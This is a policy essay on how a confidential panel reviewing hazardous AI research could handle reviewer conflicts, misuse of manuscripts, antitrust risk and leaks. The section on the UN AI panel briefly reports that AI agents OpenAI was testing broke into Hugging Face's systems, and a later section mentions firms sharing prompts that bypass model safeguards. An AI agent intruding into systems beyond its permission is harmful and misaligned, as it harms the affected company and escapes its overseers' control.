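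This suggests that a panel should consider both the size of a reviewer's tie to a lab and how exclusive it is. An academic who has consulted for four labs may be a safer reviewer than one who has advised only the authors' lab, even if the first has earned more from the industry overall. She can lose one client and still have income from the others, and her value to them may depend on a reputation for candor.

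The study is observational, so the ties may not have caused the votes. A company might invite a scientist onto its advisory board because he already likes its approach. The FDA had also excluded people with the most serious conflicts, who might show a different pattern. The results on mixed ties don't support admitting lab employees either, because a salary from one company is among the most exclusive ties.

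Biased votes don't always change the result. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing the members with conflicts would have made most tallies less favorable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority. A hazard panel has less protection against a biased vote. FDA committees often have a dozen or more voters, whereas three reviewers might decide a manuscript, and two of them may defer to the third on the technical point that matters.

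### Why disclosure is not enough

A panel short of reviewers might let conflicted members stay as long as they declare their ties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in several jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars more closely and sent the estimators a suggested figure. The estimators and one group of advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. The other two groups of advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and the estimators knew this in only one of those groups.

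Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators' figures in the same three conditions averaged about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure made the estimators more skeptical, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict.

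The experimenters suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, and may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. Either could happen on a hazard panel. A reviewer who has told his colleagues about his shares in a rival might argue harder for restriction, and they couldn't reliably tell how much to discount his argument.

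In experiments where students guessed at coins for small sums, they had no professional reputation to lose and couldn't turn down the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and the prospect of disclosing it led more of them to avoid it. Public declarations may therefore do the most good before anyone joins the panel, by discouraging a reviewer from taking a consulting contract he would have to explain. Once a reviewer has a serious conflict, disclosing it is a poor substitute for recusal.

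### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

A public dispute in September 2026 concerned the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that assesses research for governments and relies on disclosure. On September 21, the panel released a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief found that stopping this incident was no guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

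Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. In remarks to the panel, Secretary-General António Guterres described its independence as "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards".

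Both accounts could be accurate. Members can disclose everything to the UN and still have the ties that Ahmed alleges. A conflict of interest also doesn't prove that anyone changed the brief. Outsiders would need to see the declarations to judge how serious the ties are.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised this in July in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Other bodies have procedures for handling interests: the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and a standing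 IPCC committee reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish full declarations and to have a standing committee with recusal rules. They disclose that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the editor notes that the publisher has received Omidyar money.

Part of the trouble dates from the UN AI panel's founding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments could not agree on detailed principles, and that the founding resolution did not specify how to set the panel's working rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The disagreements also extend beyond industry. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according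 to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Critics on each side can cite the panel's membership. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes one member, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, as calling "investing in fear" unhelpful. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Bengio has also chaired a report for the British government, joined the advisory board of a funding program and led a project that the program funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but objects that nobody has been shown to check how the roles fit together. None of this is evidence that either scientist's judgment is biased.

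The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter option, a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Even that might not have prevented the September story, because a donor who finances both a lab and a scientist's institute creates only an indirect tie. The NeurIPS clauses probably wouldn't cover that tie either, since they apply to money from the authors' organization, not from its investors. A hazard panel could ask reviewers to name their employer's largest donors, and recuse a reviewer when one of those donors both holds a stake in an affected company and provides more than, say, a tenth of the employer's budget.

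A hazard panel would also find such accusations harder to answer. Anyone can read the UN panel's brief and judge its reasoning, but a hazard panel can't release the manuscript to show that its ruling was fair. It should therefore publish its members' declarations when it appoints them, before there is a ruling to dispute.

### When to grant a waiver

Strict recusal rules can exclude every suitable reviewer. Suppose 40 people could judge some part of the flaw-finding manuscript and would agree to serve. The panel wants three of them, including at least one who knows how labs train large models.

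| Rule, applied in order | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | – | 40 |
| Works for the authors' lab | 6 | 34 |
| Works for a competing lab | 12 | 22 |
| Had money or cloud credits from any of these labs in the past 24 months | 7 | 15 |
| Holds shares in one, beyond index funds | 4 | 11 |
| Wrote a paper with one of the authors in the past five years | 4 | 7 |
| Has close family at one of the labs, or is negotiating a job there | 2 | 5 |
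| Shares a major donor with the authors | 3 | 2 |

The donor rule would leave fewer than three reviewers in the pool, so in this example the panel should replace it with disclosure and a narrower test like the one above. That would leave five reviewers, enough for a vote. But if all five specialize in software attacks and none can judge how hard the training method would be to copy, the panel still lacks the knowledge it needs to rule.

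Changing a rule for everyone is fairer than making an exception for one person, so the panel should consider that first. If three of the four co-authors last published with the authors more than two years ago and have no other ties to them, a two-year look-back period would bring the pool back to eight. If one of them understands large-scale training, the panel doesn't need a waiver.

If every available specialist has a conflict, the panel must choose between using one of them and having no specialist. Suppose the panel would rule wrongly on 30 of every 100 such manuscripts without a specialist, and on 15 with an unconflicted one. A conflicted specialist brings the same knowledge, but the conflict turns some correct rulings into wrong ones. A waiver is worth granting if that happens on fewer than 15 manuscripts in 100. If it happens on 5, for example, the panel makes 20 mistakes in total,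 but if it happens on 20, the panel makes 35, more than it would with no specialist.

The direction of the bias matters too, because the panel can reverse a restriction but not a publication. Suppose one wrongful publication does as much harm as three wrongful restrictions, and that a third of the panel's mistakes are wrongful publications with or without the specialist. The 30 mistakes made without the specialist then do 50 units of harm (10 × 3 + 20), and the 15 made with the specialist do 25. A friend of the authors who pushes only for publication adds 3 units for each ruling he spoils, so the waiver stops being worthwhile after about eight spoiled rulings. A competitor who pushes only for restriction adds 1 unit each time and could spoil up to 25. In practice a competitor may push either way, so the panel shouldn't rely on the higher figure.

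Nobody has measured these rates for hazard review. Pham-Kanter found that a seat on the sponsor's advisory board was associated with a much larger shift in votes than exclusive financial ties in general, which gives a rough idea of which waivers are riskiest. On that evidence, a former co-author or someone who has consulted for several labs is a reasonable candidate for a waiver, but someone who is paid to advise only the authors' lab, or who is negotiating a job there, is not.

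Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the panel's deadlines should decide on waivers, because a chair who is one reviewer short will be inclined to see a compelling need. A specialist who receives a waiver should write down his technical answers before hearing his colleagues' views and should never cast the deciding vote. A hazard panel should announce its waivers only after the ruling, since a notice that a reviewer has ties to a lab could reveal that the lab has submitted something dangerous. The FDA can announce its waivers before a meeting because the meeting's subject is already public.

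If the panel grants waivers in more than about a quarter of its cases, or keeps granting them to the same person, the pool is too small and the panel should recruit more reviewers. The panel should also watch for the opposite problem, recusals so common that the same three people decide nearly every case.

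## Preventing reviewers' employers from profiting from what they read

Even with strict recusal rules, a panel will sometimes show part of a manuscript to someone who works for the authors' competitors, because nobody else can answer a technical question about it. An academic may also join a lab a year after reviewing for the panel. Either person could give their employer very valuable information.

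The employer could gain in four ways, shown here for the flaw-finding manuscript.

| Gain | Example | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a method | The reviewer's lab trains its own flaw-finding model with the authors' code | Matching code, data or text |
| Learning that an approach works | The lab drops the alternatives it was testing | Almost none |
| Learning a rival's plans | The lab realizes that a security product is coming and launches its own early | The timing of the launch, which may have other causes |
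| Delaying a rival | The reviewer argues for a six-month hold while his lab catches up | His vote and his written reasons |

A confidentiality agreement works fairly well against copying. If a rival lab's code contains the same odd variable names and bugs as the manuscript's, the authors can show a court both versions and the date the lab's employee opened the file. Knowing this may deter the employee.

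It is much harder to prove that an employer learned from a manuscript that an approach works. Suppose a lab is considering ten training methods that each cost $2 million to test, and exactly one will succeed. If it tried them one at a time in random order, it would need 5.5 tests on average. An employee who has read the manuscript can cut this to one, saving the lab an average of $9 million. He can do so without revealing anything, by arguing in a planning meeting for trying that method first, and he may have favored it already. The lab then runs its own experiments and writes its own code.

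Confidentiality agreements also usually exempt anything the recipient already knew or later develops independently. Few specialists could sign one without that exemption, because they would risk a lawsuit whenever their own research went in a similar direction. But the exemption lets a reviewer's lab claim independent development, and the claim will often be true when several labs are close to the same result.

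Business plans are easier to protect because the host can remove details such as launch dates and customers' names before review, and reviewers rarely need them to judge a hazard. A confidentiality agreement does not stop a reviewer from delaying a competitor's work by exaggerating its danger, since doing so discloses no confidential information.

### Reviewers and insiders who misused confidential work

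In *Misuse of Received Manuscripts by Peer Reviewers*, Taichman, Jackson and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2015 and 2016. About 2 percent of the 1,431 respondents said they had used information from a manuscript for their own benefit before it was published. These uses included changing their research plans, rushing a related paper of their own to a journal, and copying part of the manuscript. Thirteen percent of respondents had agreed to review partly to find out what competitors were doing, and 11 percent had shown manuscripts to colleagues without permission.

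These figures are probably too low, because more than half of the invited reviewers didn't reply and people may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey. Most respondents were academics, whose employers had less to gain than an AI lab would.

Showing a manuscript to a colleague can lead to copying. The Embassy of Good Science's *'I am really sorry'* describes a reviewer who sent an unpublished manuscript to a colleague with whom he was writing a review article. Parts of the manuscript's text ended up in their article, which was retracted.

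The *Annals* survey followed a more deliberate theft. In 2015 the journal received a study by Michael Dansinger of Tufts Medical Center and his colleagues, and later rejected it. One of the reviewers then submitted essentially the same paper to another journal as his own. He had given the study a negative report, according to CEBM, Oxford's center for evidence-based medicine. Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* reports that Dansinger discovered the published copy and that *Annals* recognized its reviewer among the authors. The other journal retracted the paper. The reviewer may have gained from delay as well as copying, if his negative report kept the real study out of print while he prepared his version.

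Staff who handle confidential files can misuse them too. HackerOne lets security researchers report software flaws to companies for rewards, so it stores dangerous information from many sources, as a hazard panel would. One of its employees had access to its database from April 4 to June 23, 2022, and contacted seven customers outside the platform, according to The Stack. TechTarget reports that the employee used the alias "rzlr" to resubmit flaws that other people had found. The employee collected rewards for them, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*. On June 22 a customer questioned whether one such report matched an earlier one by coincidence. HackerOne traced the alias to the employee and cut off the employee's access.

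Both schemes failed because someone outside recognized the stolen material. Authors who submit to a hazard panel could rarely do the same, because if a rival lab used a restricted method inside a private model, nobody outside that lab would see anything to compare with the manuscript.

### How competition changed reviewers' scores

A reviewer who calls a rival's paper hazardous in order to delay it can be hard to tell from one who is simply cautious. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested a similar incentive in a laboratory.

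Balietti describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. They also reviewed three other people's pictures per round, scoring each from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn it. Pictures with high scores went on display. Every displayed picture earned a fixed sum in one version of the game, while in the other the successful artists split the reward, so keeping a competitor out left more money for the rest.

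When artists had to split the reward, some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less. According to ratings by 620 outsiders, these exhibitions also rejected more good pictures, though exhibitions without competition accepted more poor ones.

In the experiment, players reviewing pictures marked down their competitors without knowing who they were. Hiding authors' names from a hazard panel would therefore do little to stop a lab employee from delaying work that competes with his own. A reviewer can easily defend a low score for a picture as a matter of taste, and a forecast of how attackers might use a paper is nearly as hard to disprove. But the players had no professional reputation at stake, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real reviewers would do the same.

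A panel can make it harder for reviewers to exaggerate a paper's danger by asking anyone who favors restriction to name the passage that creates the danger and the smallest cut that would remove it. Other reviewers can check these specific claims more easily than a general warning. The panel could also apply the same restriction to similar work from the reviewer's employer, although this would not deter a lab that keeps its methods private anyway.

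A delay in publication hurts some authors more than others. A lab that has to hold back a paper for six months can still use the method in its products, so it mainly loses credit and some appeal to recruits. A university group or a company that gives its models away loses much more, because publication is how other people get to use its work.

### Limiting what each reviewer learns

The surest way to stop employers from profiting is to tell reviewers less about the research, but this also makes them less able to judge the hazard.

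A panel could begin with a one-page hazard summary that explains what the work makes possible, who could use it and at what cost, but leaves out the method. For the flaw-finding model, it might state that a team with $1 million of computing power could build a system that finds serious flaws without human help. Reviewers could settle some cases from the summary alone, and those with a conflict could withdraw before opening the file. But a rival who reads the summary still learns that such a system is possible and roughly what it costs. Someone without ties to a lab should check the authors' summary against the full text.

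A stronger measure is to split the manuscript, so that one reviewer reads the training method without the results and another reads the results without the method. The first would know how to build the system but not how well it performs, although he could guess that it works, since authors don't usually send failures to a hazard panel. Splitting the manuscript may also hide the danger, because a method that looks routine can become alarming when read with a chart showing that it cut the cost of a break-in by nine-tenths. At least one unaffiliated member therefore has to read everything, and the panel has to keep the other reviewers from telling each other what they read.

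A bar on related work would stop a reviewer from working on the same problem for, say, six months after reading a manuscript. This limits the value of knowing that an approach works, at least if the field moves on in that time. But it is the safeguard most likely to drive good reviewers away, because someone who reviewed three manuscripts a year on different training methods could be barred from most of his field. California, home to several leading labs, also voids most contracts that prevent people from practicing their profession, so a broad bar might not be enforceable there. Even if a reviewer obeys the bar, his colleagues may notice which project he has suddenly left and infer what he read.

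Consultants who answer only narrow factual questions don't need to see the manuscript. The panel could ask, for example, how much longer a team would need to reproduce a result without knowing how the developers selected the training data. However, a consultant could infer from this question that data selection matters. The panel could hide the question among four invented ones, but an expert may spot the real one. A consultant who sees only questions also can't point out a danger that the panel has missed.

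Safeguards that limit what each person sees do little good if a reviewer pastes the text into a commercial AI system. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), journal editors warned that uploading a manuscript may expose it to the company behind the system. Some journals and publishers prohibit this, but the editors had still received reviews that AI appeared to have written. The company is an uninvolved third party for most journals, but on a hazard panel it might be the authors' main competitor. A professor with no ties to any lab could then give one lab's method to another while trying to save time. Because a ban alone won't be enough, the panel should give reviewers an AI system that runs on the host's own computers.

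### Proving priority without revealing the work

Authors will hesitate to submit a manuscript if a rival could later publish the same result and take the credit. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, lets them prove when they had it without revealing what it is:

1. The authors put the paper, code and data into one file, with their names and a long random number.
2. They run the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The letters "abc", for example, produce a string beginning "ba7816bf". Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from the string or to make another file that matches it.
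3. They publish the string somewhere that reliably records the date, such as the panel's public log.
4. They keep an exact copy of the file, because even a corrected typo would break the match.
5. When they eventually release the file, anyone can run it through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the file existed by that date.

Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, as Wasil and colleagues point out. He published his law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv", which he later revealed to mean *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). But a rival who guessed the sentence could have checked it against the letters. The random number prevents this, because a rival would have to guess the number as well as the content.

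A single hash works only if the authors eventually release the whole file. If the panel might let them release the results but not the training method, the authors should hash each part separately, with its own random number. Readers could then check the date of the results while the method stayed secret.

A matching hash gives the authors dated evidence if a rival publishes a copy of their paper, but it can't prevent the rival from using the idea. It also doesn't prove that the result is correct or that the authors made the discovery themselves, since a thief can hash a stolen paper.

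Hashes can protect an honest reviewer's employer too. The lab could hash its notes on the subject before its employee opens a manuscript. If the authors later accused the lab of copying, it could produce the notes to show that it already had the idea. This wouldn't help with an idea that nobody had written down.

### Wasil and colleagues' responsive release

Wasil and colleagues propose a publication policy called responsive release, which relies on this kind of timestamp. Researchers who make a potentially dangerous discovery write it up, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short "security statement" explaining why they withheld it. If another team publishes the same finding or a sufficiently similar one, the stored paper is released with its statement. If nobody does within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway.

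This reduces the pressure to publish quickly before someone else does. It would also discourage a reviewer's lab from publishing a stolen method, since doing so would cause the original to be revealed with its earlier date. It does not stop a lab from using the method privately.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The second team to publish would probably share the citations and press coverage with the first. Someone also has to decide when two findings are similar enough, and research that could improve safety might stay hidden. For the last problem, they suggest letting authors appeal by arguing that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

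Automatic release creates a more serious problem for a hazard panel. If another team publishes a vague paper on flaw-finding models that leaves out the training method, and the panel counts it as similar, releasing the stored manuscript would reveal the details that made the manuscript dangerous. A competitor could publish such a paper on purpose to force the release of a rival's method. The time limit has a similar weakness, because a method can still be dangerous when the limit expires, even if nobody has rediscovered it.

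A panel could keep the timestamp and the security statement but have a similar publication trigger a new review instead of immediate release. Members would compare the stored manuscript with what had become public and release only the parts that no longer added to the danger. The authors could still reveal enough hashed material to claim credit. The comparison would take more of the reviewers' time, and those making it should have no ties to either team.

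### When sharing manuscripts may break competition law

A panel brings together secrets from competing companies and may lead those companies to a common decision about what to release. Either can create legal risk under competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others, including exchanges of information, by their effects on competition, under a test called the rule of reason.

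A technical description of an attack carries little legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the US agencies once considered a properly structured exchange of technical cyber-threat information "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". A manuscript that reveals what a lab will launch, when, or at what price is riskier, because rivals could use it to compete less aggressively. An agreement between labs to hold back products or research, or to punish a lab that refuses, carries the greatest risk because it may restrict competition directly.

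Firms have little current US guidance on where the limits lie. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 (Cadwalader, 2026). On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them, and information sharing is one of its topics (Arnold & Porter, 2026). They were still working on new guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidelines should cover.

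In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate on slowing AI development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he called this a personal opinion. Six days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

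If employees of several labs voted to withhold a rival's training method, a court might see a resemblance to an industry slowdown, even though reviewing individual manuscripts for hazards is much narrower. A safety motive might not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that decision arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits.

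Most of the experts in that November survey opposed an exemption for AI safety cooperation, but many wanted agency guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A panel's founders should request one before accepting manuscripts. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that an unnamed senior US official said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Even a favorable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

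Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, sharing some kinds of commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or planned product features, can break this law even without proof that it affected the market. It can be enough for one company to disclose the information and a competitor to accept it, even if it passes through a third party. A host that forwards one lab's launch plans to another lab's reviewer could therefore create legal problems for everyone involved.

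The guidelines suggest that companies use "clean teams", restricted groups that handle sensitive information and stay out of commercial operations. A hazard panel could require the same separation for any consultant from a lab, but the people who best understand a new training method are often building the lab's next product.

A panel can reduce its legal risk in much the same way under both systems. The host should remove prices, launch dates, customers and computing budgets from manuscripts, and lab employees should answer technical questions but not vote. The panel should advise each company separately and leave the decision to that company. This makes an unlawful agreement less likely but also makes the panel's advice easier to ignore.

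### How the Frontier Model Forum's members share information

Large AI companies already exchange some dangerous information under legal safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI.

Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may share information about weaknesses in AI models, such as prompts that bypass safeguards, and about people trying to steal or manipulate models. They may also share evidence of dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use this information for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models,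 improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum has set up legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

If one company found a prompt that made its model give instructions for a weapon, for example, it could share the prompt with the others so they could test their own models and fix the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of such prompts, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers.

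A hazard panel could copy the Forum's narrow categories and its list of permitted uses. But the Forum's experience is weak evidence that companies would submit their most valuable research. A company loses little by telling its rivals about a prompt that breaks everyone's safeguards, whereas a new training method may be worth millions of dollars to whoever has it first.

Limits on use also work less well for a method than for a list of dangerous prompts. The Forum lets recipients use shared information to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. If the flaw-finding method were shared on those terms, a rival could build the model for its own defense, and its engineers would then know how to build one for sale.

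Outsiders can't judge how well the Forum prevents such misuse. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that broke it.

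## Estimating how likely a manuscript is to leak

A manuscript can also leak to people who were never supposed to see any of it. Founders need some estimate of this risk to decide how many reviewers to use and how many files to keep, and companies will want one before they submit anything.

### How a manuscript gets out

In a careless disclosure, someone with permission to read the file exposes it by accident. A reviewer might attach the flaw-finding paper to the wrong email, or leave the code in a folder that anyone with the link can open. AI companies have also exposed their own secrets. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions a leak of Anthropic source code that was "not a hack".

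A disloyal insider takes the file on purpose, for money, out of conviction or to please a future employer. One example is the HackerOne employee who collected rewards for other people's bug reports.

A compromised partner is an organization that the panel trusts with its files or relies on for software, and whose own staff or systems fail. It might be a reviewer's university, a security firm that receives code early to prepare defenses, or the supplier of a program the host runs. An outside intruder has no authorized access and breaks into the host's systems or a reviewer's account.

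A single leak can have more than one of these causes, since intruders often get in through somebody's carelessness. It still helps to separate the causes because they depend on different things. Careless and disloyal leaks become more likely with every additional reader, and usually expose only what the leaker could open. The risk from partners grows with the number of organizations involved. Intruders want the whole store of manuscripts and may copy all of it, even if only a few people read each one.

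The review can also reveal part of a secret even if nobody leaks the manuscript. If the panel announces that it has delayed a named lab's paper on finding software flaws, other labs learn that the work produced something alarming and roughly where to look. They might learn nearly as much from a rumor that the panel has called in three computer security specialists, or from a research group that suddenly stops discussing its project.

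Software companies face a similar problem, because an update that repairs a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* quotes Microsoft describing a race between attackers and security vendors to reverse-engineer its monthly updates. An update reveals much more than a notice of restriction would, since attackers can inspect the changed code. Nobody seems to have measured how much a bare notice would help a competent research team. That presumably depends on the wording, since "a training method that makes break-ins cheaper" reveals much more than "a manuscript on cybersecurity".

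### The chance of at least one leak

Wasil and colleagues illustrate the risk from people with a short calculation. They suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it, so the chance that any one person leaks it, p, is 0.5 percent. If each person's behavior is independent of everyone else's, the chance that two people both keep the secret is 0.995 × 0.995, and the chance that n people all keep it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

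1 − (1 − p)^n

With 500 people, the chance of a leak comes to 92 percent, which matches the published figure. With 100 people, it is 39 percent. The published figure of 60 percent is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.

A hazard panel would show each manuscript to far fewer people. If 12 people see it, counting reviewers, screeners, consultants and the host's staff, the chance of a leak is 6 percent. But if the panel handles 30 manuscripts a year, there are 360 occasions on which someone could leak something, and the chance of at least one leak during the year is 84 percent.

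The 0.5 percent is an assumption, and Wasil and colleagues offer no data for it. The results change a great deal with other values.

| Chance that one reader leaks one manuscript | One manuscript, 12 readers | 30 manuscripts a year, 4 readers each | 30 manuscripts a year, 12 readers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 45% | 84% |
| 2% | 22% | 91% | Over 99% |

The 0.5 percent figure may be too low, since 11 percent of the *Annals* reviewers had shown manuscripts to colleagues without permission. That is a share of reviewers, not manuscripts, and hazard reviewers would probably take more care because most medical papers aren't dangerous. Most of those colleagues presumably did no harm. But a panel that counted every unauthorized showing as a leak could easily fall in the bottom row of the table.

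To bring the yearly risk down to 10 percent with 12 readers per manuscript, the panel would need p to be about 0.03 percent, or one leak in 3,400 readings. It could not check whether it had achieved this, because at 30 manuscripts a year it would take more than nine years to complete 3,400 readings.

### Why leaks are not independent

The 84 percent figure is calculated as if all 360 readings were independent. In practice, the same people read many of the manuscripts, and some readers are more careless than others.

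Suppose that 19 reviewers in 20 never leak anything and the twentieth leaks one in every ten manuscripts he reads. The average chance of a leak per reading is still 0.5 percent. If the panel picks 12 people at random and all of them read all 30 manuscripts, the chance of at least one leak during the year is about 44 percent instead of 84 percent, mainly because the panel has a 54 percent chance of having no careless member. But a panel with one careless member would leak about three manuscripts a year.

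Break-ins are an extreme case. Suppose the only possible leak were a break-in, with a 6 percent chance each year, in which an intruder copied all 30 manuscripts. The average loss is just under two manuscripts a year in all three versions, but the versions differ in whether the panel loses manuscripts one at a time or all together, and losing 30 dangerous methods at once could easily end the panel.

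The independence assumption also fails in smaller ways. Reviewers with the same deadline take the same shortcuts, such as reading on a personal laptop. A very valuable manuscript tempts everyone who sees it and attracts thieves who would ignore an ordinary one. After a leak is discovered, people are more careful for a while.

The formula is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for forecasting. For example, if p is 0.5 percent, a thirteenth reader adds about half a percentage point to each manuscript's risk of leaking, and the panel can ask whether his expertise is worth the added risk. The formula has no term for the host's own security.

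### Break-ins at stores of software flaws

Wasil and colleagues thought that a private repository could hold unpublished results "with only marginal risks of leaks or espionage", but said it would need protection from adversaries. Their example of an existing repository was a registry where social scientists file plans for their trials, which few spies would want. Lists of unrepaired software flaws are more like a hazard panel's files, because many of the entries would help a reader carry out an attack.

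The table covers thefts from such lists, leaks from a program that shares them, and a break-in at a contractor to AI labs.

| Case | Route | How long it went unnoticed | Established | Suspected or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Bugzilla, disclosed 2015 | Intruder with a user's reused password | About a year, perhaps two | Theft of flaw reports; one attack that used them | Access before September 2014 |
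| Microsoft's bug database, breached 2013 | Intruder | Not reported; the public learned in 2017 | Break-in, according to five former employees | Whether attackers used the stolen flaws |
| Microsoft's partner program, 2012 | Partner | Days after the code appeared online | A partner broke its confidentiality agreement | Why it did so |
| Microsoft's partner program, 2025 | Possibly a partner | Unknown | Attacks began a day before the fix | Whether anyone leaked |
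| F5, disclosed 2025 | Intruder | More than a year and a half | Theft of source code and flaw details | Who was behind it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Compromised software supplier | Not reported | The attack affected the company | How much the hackers took, including labs' secrets |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks its bugs in a system called Bugzilla and hides the dangerous reports from most users. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains that an intruder took over the account of someone with special access, who had apparently reused the password on another website, which had been breached. The intruder opened 185 hidden reports, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the severe flaws. The other ten remained unfixed for between a few days and 335 days after the intruder read about them. An attacker used one of those ten to collect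 private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

Mozilla could be this exact because its logs recorded which reports the intruder had opened and when. Mozilla was also fortunate that most of the severe flaws were already harmless to users with the latest version. A hazard panel would be less fortunate, because no fix can make a stolen training method harmless.

Microsoft's case was probably more serious but is much less certain. Interaksyon's *BACK IN 2013* (2017), a Reuters story, reports that skilled hackers used a flaw in the Java programming language to get into employees' Macs at several technology companies and then moved into the companies' networks. At Microsoft they reached the database of unfixed flaws in its own products, including Windows, which former employees said was protected by little more than a password. Microsoft discovered the breach in early 2013,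 and its public statement that February mentioned a small number of infected computers but not the database.

Microsoft then tried to find out whether anyone had used the stolen flaws by comparing the dates of later attacks with the dates when each flaw entered the database and was fixed. According to the former employees, the study found that attackers had used flaws from the database but could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought there was too little evidence to settle the matter, partly because Microsoft relied on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks began, and the best attacks don't cause crashes. A stolen training method used inside a private model would be even harder to trace.

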